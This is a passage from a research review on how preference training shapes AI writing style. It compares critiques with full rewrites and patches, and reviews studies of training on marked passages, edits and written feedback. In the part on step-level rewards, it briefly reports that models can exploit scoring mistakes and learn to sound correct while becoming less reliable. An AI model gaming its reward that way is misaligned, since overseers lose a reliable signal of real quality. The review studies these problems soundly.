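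*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reports the main contrary result. It compared four base models with their tuned versions on 24 features, such as headings, bullet points and the phrase "delve into", and found no statistically significant difference in how far the rates of these features were from human rates. But four pairs are too few to rule out a large effect, and in three of them the gap from human rates more than doubled after tuning. Mahapatra's alternative explanation is still worth considering. It is that people mostly ask models for explanations, so models draw on the formal, expository part of what they learned. A request to improve a story might likewise lead a model to write formal, edited prose, whatever the raters preferred.

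Base models may also be a poor baseline for writing without an assistant's habits. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well, and the researchers noted that it was the last model in their comparison to be trained without text generated by earlier models. If newer base models have picked up the assistant style from the web, comparing them with tuned models will understate the effect of post-training.

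None of these experiments compares how a base model and its tuned version revise the same draft. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) provides indirect evidence from conversations, where base models generally adapted to the style of the preceding text more than instruction-tuned models did, although the tuned models repeated more names. If that carries over to rewriting, tuned models would be less likely to keep a writer's style. But replying is a different task from editing, because a good reply should differ from the message it answers.

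The comparison is difficult because base models don't reliably follow an instruction to revise. Researchers could instead compare versions of one model from before and after preference training, since both can follow instructions, by having each revise the same drafts under the same prompt. They could also repeat the preference training with pairs in which smoothness and quality were unrelated. If drift grew during ordinary preference training but not with the balanced pairs, the case against whole-output ratings would be much stronger.

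In *When Models Edit Too Much*, DPO was among the methods that taught models to repair code with fewer changes. Both DPO and reinforcement learning worked on unfamiliar kinds of bugs, and reinforcement learning produced much smaller edits at nearly the same success rate. The success rate of supervised fine-tuning fell from 93.2 per cent on familiar bugs to 45.8 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Optimising for preferences can therefore teach models to make smaller edits, provided that the training rewards them.

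### Why critiques may be less exposed

Typicality has most influence on choices between alternatives that are about equally useful. A rewrite of Teo's paragraph contains dozens of these choices, and each can move the text towards common phrasing. Raters judge a critique of the date mainly on whether it gives the right year. If 95 per cent of them look up the year and prefer the correct critique, the formula with β = 0.1 gives odds of about 6 trillion to 1 in its favour. A 60 per cent majority for smoother wording contributes only 58 to 1, so smoother wording could hardly make up for a wrong year.

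The rewrite would probably get the year right too, for the same reason. The critique has the advantage that its style doesn't enter the paragraph. Even if a model worded every critique in the same bland way, the writer could still change one digit and keep the glare.

This protection is weaker when the critique concerns taste. A model that has learned to prefer typical prose might object to the glare itself, and a writer who accepted the objection would make the same change as a rewrite. Raters may also reward long critiques that cover every topic, which could encourage the checklist habit that Ghiasvand and colleagues found in critiques of photographs.

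Training can also damage a model's ability to recognise an alternative it doesn't favour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. The models increasingly gave that side's answer by default. They also became worse at identifying which of two answers expressed the opposing value, even when given a description of that value. A critic with the same problem might not recognise that an unusual phrase suits the writer's purpose.

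Dierking and colleagues studied values and made the training deliberately one-sided, so the effect on judgments of style could be weaker. They also found that further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the models' ability to answer from the opposing side, while mostly leaving their default answers unchanged. A developer might similarly be able to train a critic to recognise many good styles, even if the same model still writes in only one.

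## Acting on a critique by editing parts or rewriting everything

A model that accepts the note about the moon landing can replace just "1968" or rewrite the whole paragraph about Teo with the right year. Rewriting the paragraph puts more sound material at risk. Either kind of revision can also fail because the model ignores the advice, can't carry it out, or follows advice that wasn't worth taking.

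### Detect, rewrite and replace

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) built an editing procedure that separates finding a fault from fixing it. They first asked eight writers with training in creative writing to mark and rewrite weak passages in 200 model-written paragraphs, and to label each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the 50 labels into seven categories.

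| Fault | One of the writers' edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward wording | "seemed to hover" became "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" became "His words started to slur" |
| Needless exposition | "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" became "cast a long shadow" |
| Cliché | A realization that "settled over her like a heavy blanket" became "Her mother would never come back" |
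| Purple prose | "The sobs emerged from this deep well of unspoken expectations" became, in part, "She cried for unfairness" |
| Lack of detail | "a series of whispered concerns" about a doctor became a list of the pains he treated |
| Inconsistent tense | "began to drift" became "drifted" |

Eighteen writers then used these categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The collection, LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), contains 8,035 local edits, about eight per paragraph. Nearly three-quarters were replacements, 18 per cent were deletions and 8 per cent were insertions. The first four faults in the table accounted for 83 per cent of the edits. The three models had much the same faults in similar proportions.

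Skilled editors often disagree about what needs changing. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two about six. Their marked passages agreed with a precision of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.23 if the category also had to match. One paragraph described numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer called this a cliché and changed it to "The numbers stared back", another replaced it with a new image, and the third deleted it as redundant. So a model's edits can differ from any one writer's without being wrong.

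The automatic version has three steps. A model lists the problem passages in a paragraph and assigns each to a category. It then rewrites each passage using a prompt for that category, which includes 25 examples of writers' edits. The new passages replace the old ones, and the rest of the paragraph stays the same. In the first step, the best models had a precision of 0.46 when compared with the writers, not far below the writers' agreement with one another.

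Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing where each version came from. A writer's edit had an average rank of about 1.5, the model's edit 1.99 and the unedited paragraph about 2.5. The model had to find the problem passages itself in half of the paragraphs, and in the other half it was given passages a writer had marked. Its average rank was 1.99 in both cases, so Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that the model was limited by how well it rewrote problem passages rather than how well it found them.

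An average rank doesn't show how much better one version is than another. A version that usually comes second scores about 2 whether it is nearly the best or barely better than the worst. But the individual edits support the conclusion. The models were good at simplifying purple prose and cutting explanations from the ends of sentences, but mostly failed to add specific detail. In one case, a writer had a character always leave "a 22% tip", while the model only paraphrased the original sentence.

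The study shows that editing marked passages can improve a model's draft. It doesn't show that this works better than a full rewrite, because none of the versions was fully rewritten. Models also wrote the original drafts, so there was no human author's voice to preserve.

### How the risk grows with the amount rewritten

Suppose that each sentence a model redrafts has a 2 per cent chance of containing a new fault, independently of the others. The chance of at least one new fault in *n* redrafted sentences is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 55 per cent for a rewrite of 40 sentences and 6 per cent for an edit of three. The average number of new faults is 0.8 for the rewrite and 0.06 for the edit.

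Real faults probably aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can spoil several sentences. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every sentence right or every sentence wrong, a rewrite would have only a 2 per cent chance of containing any new faults. The average number of new faults would still be 0.8, so it is the safer basis for comparison.

The calculation also assumes that a patched sentence is as safe as a sentence in a full rewrite, but a patch can clash with the text around it. If an editor cut the sentence about the photo from Teo's paragraph, the question "Was he right?" would have nothing to refer to. A model rewriting the paragraph would be more likely to notice the gap. Still, the edit would be as likely as the rewrite to introduce a fault only if each of the three patches had a 24 per cent chance of going wrong, which is twelve times the assumed rate.

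A rewrite can also remove faults that the critic missed, as the experts who revised the coach's letter did. If both methods fix the marked faults, and all faults matter equally, the rewrite is better when it removes more than 0.74 unnoticed faults on average (0.8 − 0.06). A rough draft could easily contain that many, but a polished one might contain none.

Damage can also build up over a series of requests. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25 per cent of a document's content. The damage came from occasional severe errors, though a steady loss of 1.4 per cent per interaction would produce the same total.

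### Comparing patches with whole files

A direct test would give a model a text and a critique of it, then compare the model's patch with its full rewrite. Few such tests seem to exist, and the clearest ones involve code or configuration files, where software can check the result.

Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, gave two models 83 tasks that each required changing one setting in a configuration file. Each model attempted every task five times. When the models had to write out the whole file, Gemini 3.7 Flash made the right change and no others only 2.4 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 97.6 per cent of the time. A capable model can therefore copy a long file almost perfectly, but on six of the tasks Sonnet succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

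The models also wrote their changes as diffs, a standard format that lists the lines to remove and add, with their line numbers. Strict software rejected nearly all of these, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. A more tolerant program applied 96 per cent of Sonnet's diffs, but 14 per cent of those produced the wrong result without any warning. Only about 83 per cent were therefore correct, which made Sonnet's diffs less reliable than its whole files. A third program located each change by its surrounding text and skipped any whose position was uncertain. It applied 67.5 per cent of the changes correctly and none incorrectly.

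Davineni recommends having the model name only the setting and its new value, and having ordinary code make the edit. The code worked in all 415 runs, but the setting and value were supplied in the test, so it didn't measure whether models can specify the right edit. Nearly all of the tasks also involved the same file.

Search-and-replace edits avoid line numbers but can still change the wrong text. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted known-correct revisions into this format and found that applying them reproduced the revision only 81 to 94 per cent of the time. The failures occurred when the text to be replaced appeared more than once, as is common in prose, and the software changed the first match. A patch to Teo's paragraph would be ambiguous if it searched for "he" but not if it searched for "July 1968".

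Patches did better than full rewrites at repairing solutions to competitive programming problems. In *Solvita* (2026), models had up to eight rounds to fix their programs. On one set of problems, GPT-5.4 solved 82.4 per cent with patches and 75.8 per cent when it wrote a new program each time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 80.6 and 73.9 per cent.

Andrejev (2026), in *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, found the opposite with two very small models, each trained separately to write patches and to write whole files. On about 1,790 programming tasks, 90 per cent of the larger model's whole files passed an automatic check, compared with 50 per cent of those it produced through patches. Patches were competitive only when a task needed few of them. Some tasks asked for a new file, so they didn't test the main advantage of a patch, which is that it preserves the rest of an existing file.

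These results favour patches for small changes that can be placed exactly by software. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Copilot's model for code suggestions used to rewrite a whole window of code around each edit, but now writes patches tied to particular lines. It can also return an empty answer when nothing needs changing, which a request for a rewrite doesn't allow.

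*Reviser* is the closest comparison for prose, but it used small models trained separately for each method. How well one capable model uses both methods on the same piece of prose is largely untested.

### Advice that models don't follow

Early systems that combined critique with revision generally had the model rewrite its whole answer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticised its own answer against a written principle and revised it, and the developers then trained the model on the revisions. Self-Refine (2023) had one model draft, critique and revise in a loop, without further training. Neither system guaranteed that the revision would follow the critique, and Saunders and colleagues had already found that models could often improve a summary about as much without a critique.

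More precise feedback seemed to improve revisions. In *LLMRefine*, Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) trained a model to give the location, type and severity of each error in a text. A second model revised translations, summaries and long answers better with this feedback than with only a score. The feedback was useful even though only about 30 per cent of the text the first model marked in translations matched errors marked by human experts. One pass often left some errors, so the system repeated the process up to ten times.

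Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model could improve with nearly ideal feedback in *Feedback Friction*. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without giving the answer away. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds. All five models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score they would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended up 15 to 25 per cent short of that score.

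The researchers had another model classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 never corrected. Depending on the task, it attributed 63 to 100 per cent of them to the solver's failure to use clear, accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. The 100 per cent figures include AIME, which has only 30 problems, so they rest on very few errors.

Difficulty can't fully explain the plateau. On a question with four options, a model that ruled out each rejected choice would be right by the fourth attempt, but the models often kept choosing the same one or two options. Scores rose when the researchers generated 25 new answers at a time and removed any that had already failed, but they still fell short of the target. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between the plateau and the models' confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps.

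These are older models, and most of the tasks required them to solve a problem from hints. Changing "1968" to "1969" when the critique gives the right year is much easier. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested feedback closer to this kind. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant faults in answers to 500 difficult requests, such as reversing a cause and its effect or deleting an essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve the answers, given different amounts of information about the fault. The table shows how often they fixed it.

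| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the fault | 86% | 49% |
| That the answer was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Telling the models only that the answer was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of full instructions. Identifying the fault helped more, and also including the remedy helped more still. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, so the exact differences between rows are less certain.

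The benefit also appeared in real conversations where users had complained about an answer. Their comments raised the share of complaints the models addressed from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen. However, a model graded these revisions, and its grades agreed only weakly with a human check of the real conversations. The human annotators also said they couldn't rule out that the revisions had introduced new faults.

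A judge may not notice when a model has followed a critique. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the fault only when it had the feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the corrected answer in 55 per cent of the cases with planted faults and 34 per cent of those from real conversations. Yet it chose the original answer over the version with a planted fault at least 96 per cent of the time.

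In that easier comparison, the fault was nearly the only difference. Two separate revisions differ in many ways, which can hide the important change, as Kaliutau also found. The harder comparison also included only faults that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix unaided, and these may be harder for a judge to spot. The revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of stylistic changes, and the researchers think these swayed the judge. A developer who always kept the revision the judge preferred would often discard the only one that fixed the problem.

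### Critiques that ask for too much

A critique can be accurate and detailed but too difficult for the model that has to act on it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) call this a reachability gap in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. In one example, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B each critiqued the same martial-arts story, and Qwen3-8B revised the story once from each critique. A judging model scored the quality of Qwen3-32B's critique at 9.00 out of 10 and Qwen3-8B's at 8.33. But it scored the revision from Qwen3-32B's critique at 3.50 for how well it followed that critique, compared with 8.75 for the revision from Qwen3-8B's.

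The smaller critic had recommended a few fairly self-contained changes, such as adding a former rival and expanding the mentor's role. The larger one recommended coordinated changes to the symbolism, character motives, climax, ending and dialogue. Qwen3-8B added some of the symbols but didn't connect the rival to the climax. In another case, the larger critic specified a poem of 12 to 14 lines, and the revised poem had 17.

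Kim and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, and they didn't show that the more ambitious critiques produced worse writing. Over 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-8B followed the larger critic's advice slightly less closely, but its revisions improved by 0.09 points more on a 10-point scale. Giving the larger critic's advice to a larger reviser added 0.31 points to the improvement. Perhaps a critic could also break a redesign into smaller requests, much as the adults repaired the dolphin text one change at a time.

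The researchers also measured how much of the improvement came from the critique itself. Qwen3-8B's first drafts scored 72.33 out of 100, and the table shows how much its revisions gained from different kinds of advice.

| Advice given to the reviser | Improvement |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | +1.01 |
| A critique written for a different text | +0.55 |
| A critique by a much larger model, gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
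| A critique by a model trained to help this reviser | +2.78 |

About a third of the largest improvement came from having a second attempt alone. The much larger critic added only about half a point to that, while the trained critic, with just 8 billion parameters, added 1.8. Its training rewarded critiques that identified a real weakness, that the reviser followed, and that improved the intended part of the text. But the reviser always wrote the whole text out again, and the scores don't measure how much good material was lost that way.

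### Choosing which changes to make

When nobody has marked the faults, the model also has to decide what to change. Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025), in *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to suggest improvements to 22 documents. The models mostly suggested adding or explaining something. Expert editors, who worked on five of the documents, more often suggested removing, replacing or rewriting existing text. The researchers had filtered the models' suggestions to make them more varied, so the unfiltered suggestions may be even less varied.

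About ten people rated each of 300 suggestions from the models. The researchers then asked the models which suggestions were worth accepting, and none could reliably pick the ones people liked, even with examples and the full document. This matters for local editing because a model can perfectly execute a small change that it shouldn't have made.

The models then revised documents in ten rounds, with five suggestions in each. Claude carried out its suggestions most accurately, but readers rated its revisions lowest. It inserted far more text than the other models, and larger insertions tended to get lower ratings and larger deletions higher ones. GPT-4o made smaller changes, and its documents improved steadily. Even when each edit is local and correctly executed, fifty of them can change what a document is about. These models are now old, and newer ones may choose better edits.

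Tying each edit to a specific criterion may help. In Du, Zuo and colleagues' *CriticGen* (2026), one model writes criteria for a particular answer, and another gives a score, a reason, a concrete instruction and a revised answer for each criterion. GPT-5 judged 73 per cent of the revised answers better than the originals, 20 per cent no different and 7 per cent worse. It judged each revision only on the criterion that the revision was meant to address, so it could have missed other ways in which the answer got worse.

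The system wrote about eight criteria per answer. If someone made eight such changes, each with an independent 6.7 per cent chance of making the answer worse, the chance of at least one harmful change would be 43 per cent. Acting on a long list of mostly good suggestions can therefore be nearly as risky as the rewrite of 40 sentences.

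## Training on marked spans and edits instead of ratings

A writer who accepts a bad suggestion can undo it, but bad feedback is harder to undo in training because the model becomes more likely to produce whatever the feedback rewards. A faithful supervision signal should therefore pass four tests.

| Test | What the feedback should do | Feedback on Teo's paragraph that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mark a real fault | "No astronaut wore a wind-up watch" |
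| Location | Show where the fault is | "6 out of 10" |
| Isolation | Avoid rewarding unrelated changes | A vote for the full rewrite because it has the right date |
| Coverage | Deal with what matters | A note about a comma that ignores the date |

Isolation and coverage often conflict. Two paragraphs that differ only in the date isolate the date, but a model trained on that pair learns nothing about the rest of the paragraph.

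### How much a preference reveals about one sentence

Suppose two outputs differ in nine equally important sentences, and a separate coin toss decides which output has the better version of each. A judge who makes no mistakes prefers the output with more of the better versions. How often does the preferred output have the better version of the fourth sentence?

The other eight sentences split four against four with probability 70/256, or about 27 per cent. In that case the fourth sentence decides the comparison. Otherwise the other eight decide it, and the preferred output has the better fourth sentence only half the time. For any odd number of parts *n*, the probability is:

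½ + ½ × C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here C(n−1, (n−1)/2) is the number of ways the other parts can split evenly. The result is 64 per cent for nine parts and 54 per cent for 101. Even a perfect judgment of two long outputs is therefore barely better than a coin toss for telling which has the better version of any one sentence. If the outputs differ in only one part, the figure is 100 per cent.

Whole-output ratings still contain information about which version of a part is better, but extracting it takes many ratings. If the same choice recurred in pairs of outputs with nine parts each, a majority vote over about 35 pairs would identify the better version 95 per cent of the time. With 101 parts, it would take about 420 pairs. Both figures assume that the parts vary independently.

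The assumption that each change is a coin toss matters as much as the number of parts. A competent editor's changes aren't random. If each edit has a 90 per cent chance of being an improvement, then preferring the edited version is right about any one edit 90 per cent of the time, whether there are nine edits or 101. So a pair of texts can differ in many places and still be a good guide to each change, as long as somebody had a sound reason for making it.

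### Early tests on sentences and steps

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, ran an early experiment that comes close to testing only the effect of where the reward is placed. They trained GPT-2, an old and small model, to write less toxic text in two ways, both using the same software to score toxicity from 0 to 1. In one version, the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the score for the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the score of the text before that sentence was added minus the score after. For any one prompt, the sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant.

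The researchers sampled four texts for each prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. The average of these scores was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per text, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. Sentence rewards also worked in fewer training steps and kept the text more fluent. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so the benefit might be different for an essay.

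Wu and colleagues also collected human feedback on answers to factual questions. Annotators marked irrelevant phrases and false statements, and noted missing information. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement. The researchers therefore trained their reward models on sentences and parts of sentences instead of the exact marks.

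The model trained on ordinary preferences made fewer factual errors than before training but more errors of relevance, repetition and coherence. The model trained on the marks did better on every type of error. But when annotators compared whole answers, they preferred those from the model trained on the marks in 30.5 per cent of cases and those from the other model in 24.5 per cent, with the rest tied. On 200 questions that is 61 wins to 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

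The rewards had to cover both relevance and accuracy. Without the reward for relevance, the model copied large amounts of the source material, which made its answers about three-quarters longer. It answered directly but invented facts when trained without the reward for accuracy.

In mathematics, researchers compared feedback on final answers, known as outcome supervision, with feedback on each step, known as process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats preferences between whole outputs as an extension of outcome supervision, so the comparison is relevant to writing too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps across 75,000 model-written solutions, and used the labels to train a reward model. They used labels only up to the first wrong step, so the labels add nothing to a single verdict on the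 whole solution when it is correct, and add only the location of the first error when it is wrong.

The resulting reward model, choosing among many solutions to each problem, picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. It beat a model trained on outcomes, but the two were trained on different solutions. In a smaller experiment with identical solutions, the model trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data, although those labels came from a large reward model, not people. Lightman and colleagues trained models only to choose between solutions, not to write better ones. They also cite an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, in which supervising steps and supervising outcomes led to similar final performance on grade-school problems.

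Step labels were expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. They first estimated the labels by statistical sampling and later had language models judge the steps (*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, 2026). The resulting scores apply to specific steps, but they can be wrong. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a model trained directly on step scores can exploit mistakes in the scoring without reasoning any better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

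Mathematics has an easier alternative, since software can often check the final answer. But *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only the answer encourages models to guess and check instead of deriving a result, because both methods earn the same reward. It proposes penalising bad methods during training. Most prose has no final answer to check, so the choice is between imperfect judgments of the whole text and of its parts.

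### Turning marked passages into preference pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues tested whether marks on passages make better preference pairs than ordinary comparisons. They took documents such as restaurant reviews and news stories, had GPT-4.1 write difficult questions about them, and sampled two answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B. Four annotators marked passages they liked or disliked and chose reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy". The annotators also chose which of the two answers they preferred.

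The dataset has 277 annotated responses, with 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones. Marking a pair of responses took 455 seconds on average, 9 per cent longer than the 419 seconds needed to choose between them. An ordinary choice produces one preference pair, and the marks on the two responses produce about nine more. The extra pairs take little extra time because the annotators have to read both answers carefully anyway.

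Llama then revised its own responses, dealing with one disliked passage at a time from beginning to end. This produced 1,303 edit steps, each with a version before and after. The edits weren't strictly local. The researchers prompted Llama to output the entire response each time and allowed it to adjust the surrounding text, though they discarded and regenerated sequences that failed a check on how much had changed. Some edits were also quite large. In an answer about a disappointing plate of nachos, Llama replaced a sentence about generous toppings with two longer ones.

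The researchers used these revisions to train the same Llama model in several ways, then compared the results.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fully edited responses, used as examples to imitate | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original response against its first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
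| Original response against the fully edited one | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

Elo is a rating system best known from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. The model trained on the full set of stepwise edits rated 169 points above the one trained on ordinary pairs, which implies that people would prefer its answers 73 per cent of the time. Its 22-point lead over the model trained on fully edited pairs implies 53 per cent and is not statistically significant. The human ratings come from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, so even the lead over ordinary pairs could be as small as 4 points or as large as 247.

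The results support using marked passages to create training pairs, but they don't show that small differences within a pair work better than large ones. The "fully edited" response also came from marked passages and successive edits. Nobody tested a rewrite that Llama produced without the marks, so the results can't be used to compare local editing with free rewriting. The near tie also fits the earlier calculation. Each change in the fully edited version responded to a complaint, so combining several changes in one pair may not have blurred the signal much.

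Like the stepwise pairs, the pairs with only a first edit differ in just one revision, and the reduced comparison used 277 of each. The model judge still rated the model trained on first edits 167 points lower. The first edit always dealt with the earliest marked passage, so training never showed the model how to fix later problems, which probably explains the gap.

Accuracy is harder to assess, because the annotators hardly agreed at all about which passages to mark. They agreed moderately about which response was better, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. CH-Wang and colleagues reply that nobody asked the annotators to mark everything, so leaving a passage unmarked doesn't mean they approved of it. That is reasonable, and professional editors in the study of model-written paragraphs also chose different passages. But a mark then shows what bothered one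 reader, and training on four people's marks could teach a model those people's tastes.

The stepwise edits produced nearly identical pairs, and training on them with DPO sometimes made the model degenerate badly. DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the better and worse texts, relative to the original model. When the texts share almost all their words, this can make both less likely even as the gap widens, and the lost probability can go to much worse text. The researchers got better results from a related method designed for such pairs. They used DPO for the ordinary pairs, where it worked best, so the two kinds of data were compared using different training methods.

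All of this involved one fairly small model, and CH-Wang and colleagues say it is unknown whether the approach would improve leading models.

### A reward model that learned from editors

Researchers can also train a reward model on edits. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,000 pairs from LAMP, the collection of model-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They trained a fairly small model both to pick the edited version and to predict a quality score from 1 to 10. To test it, they combined five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments about which of two texts is better written. Experts made the judgments in four of the datasets, and members of the public voted in the fifth. The table shows how often four of the judges tested agreed with these human judgments, in per cent.

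| Dataset | Edit-trained model | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against model text | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Longer texts, mixed origins | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| LAMP test pairs | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Human against human text | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Public votes on model text | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average of the five | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

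Most general models scored near the 50 per cent expected from guessing. OpenAI's o1 averaged 51.7 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 46.0 per cent. But GPT-4o scored 7.5 per cent on the first dataset, which means it preferred the model-written text almost every time. In one example, a language model chose its own version of a restaurant scene over the original by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A developer who used such a judge to label preference pairs would push the trained model further towards the style that writers had been editing out.

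The edit-trained model's lead over o3 is less general than the averages suggest. Pangram, which only detects AI-written text, got every pair in the first dataset right, so a judge can succeed there without assessing quality. Without that dataset, the edit-trained model averages 67.9 per cent and o3 63.5 per cent. All of the remaining lead comes from LAMP's own test pairs, since o3 did as well or better on the other three datasets. Still, the edit-trained model learned more than how to spot AI text, because it beat Pangram by 20 points on pairs in which people wrote both versions.

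The model trained on professional edits agreed with public votes 51.0 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Those votes are partly predictable, though they are noisy and can reflect things other than writing quality. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with what appear to be the same votes 65.3 per cent of the time. Training on professional edits therefore seems to teach a standard that the public doesn't share, and whether that is a defect depends on who will read the text.

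Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also used the reward model to choose between edits. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to follow their earlier editing procedure, then had the models produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. After discarding any version that scored below the draft, they asked nine professional writers to rank the draft, a random remaining edit and the highest-scoring edit. The average rank was 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit, where 1 is best. The random edit ranked only slightly better than the draft, even though it had scored at least as high, so choosing well among the edits contributed more than the editing itself.

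An individual writer was also more likely to agree with the reward model when its two scores were further apart. The rate of agreement was 55 per cent when the scores were within half a point of each other and 80 per cent when they were more than three points apart. When the researchers applied the professional edits to test paragraphs one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although training had included only unedited and fully edited versions. A score for the whole text can thus respond to small improvements if the model was trained on the right pairs, but using it to locate a fault still requires comparing the versions before and after each edit.

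Explanations may also help. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B averaged 57.6 per cent when trained on pairs alone and 70.2 per cent when the training data also included reasons for each preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those reasons, imitating a few examples by professional writers. Explanations weren't necessary for good results, however, since the best reward model was much smaller and trained without them.

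### Feedback in words

Written feedback can describe faults that are hard to mark in the text, such as a missing argument. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much written feedback could reduce the amount of expert feedback needed. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Stronger Claude models stood in for human experts, commenting in detail on each output and scoring it.

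Ye and Benton first trained both models directly on the experts' scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs, and treated the resulting improvement as the maximum achievable. They then trained a weaker model to imitate the experts' comments and scores, and used it as the reward model, updating it with fresh expert feedback every few hundred steps. The story-writing model achieved about 80 per cent of the maximum improvement with a twentieth of the expert feedback, and all of it with a third. The experiment-planning model achieved all of it with a tenth.

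A reward model trained only on the experts' scores did much worse with the same number of graded stories. Within 200 steps of every update, the story-writing model was earning higher rewards for stories that the expert considered worse. A reward model trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores.

That is fairly strong evidence that comments contain something useful that a score lacks. Part of the benefit might come from reasoning, because the reward models trained on comments wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while the other gave a number immediately. The "experts" were also language models, and they graded the final results too. The comments addressed whole stories and plans without necessarily marking passages, so the experiment supports written feedback more than local feedback.

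A written critique can also be wrong when the verdict attached to it is right. This is a problem for generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses and then pick the better one, because developers usually reward them only for the right verdict. Suppose a model finds a sound reason in 60 per cent of cases and guesses in the rest. Half of its guesses will be right, so its verdict will be correct 80 per cent of the time, and a quarter of those correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Training would reinforce the critiques that came with the lucky guesses along with the sound ones.

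Wang and colleagues found similar rates when they compared models' critiques with human ones. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 33.6 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In one example, a user wanted a message to comfort a friend who had lost a job, and the human critic objected that one response played down the friend's pain with forced cheerfulness. In another, a model correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution but praised both as factually correct, although one contained historical errors.

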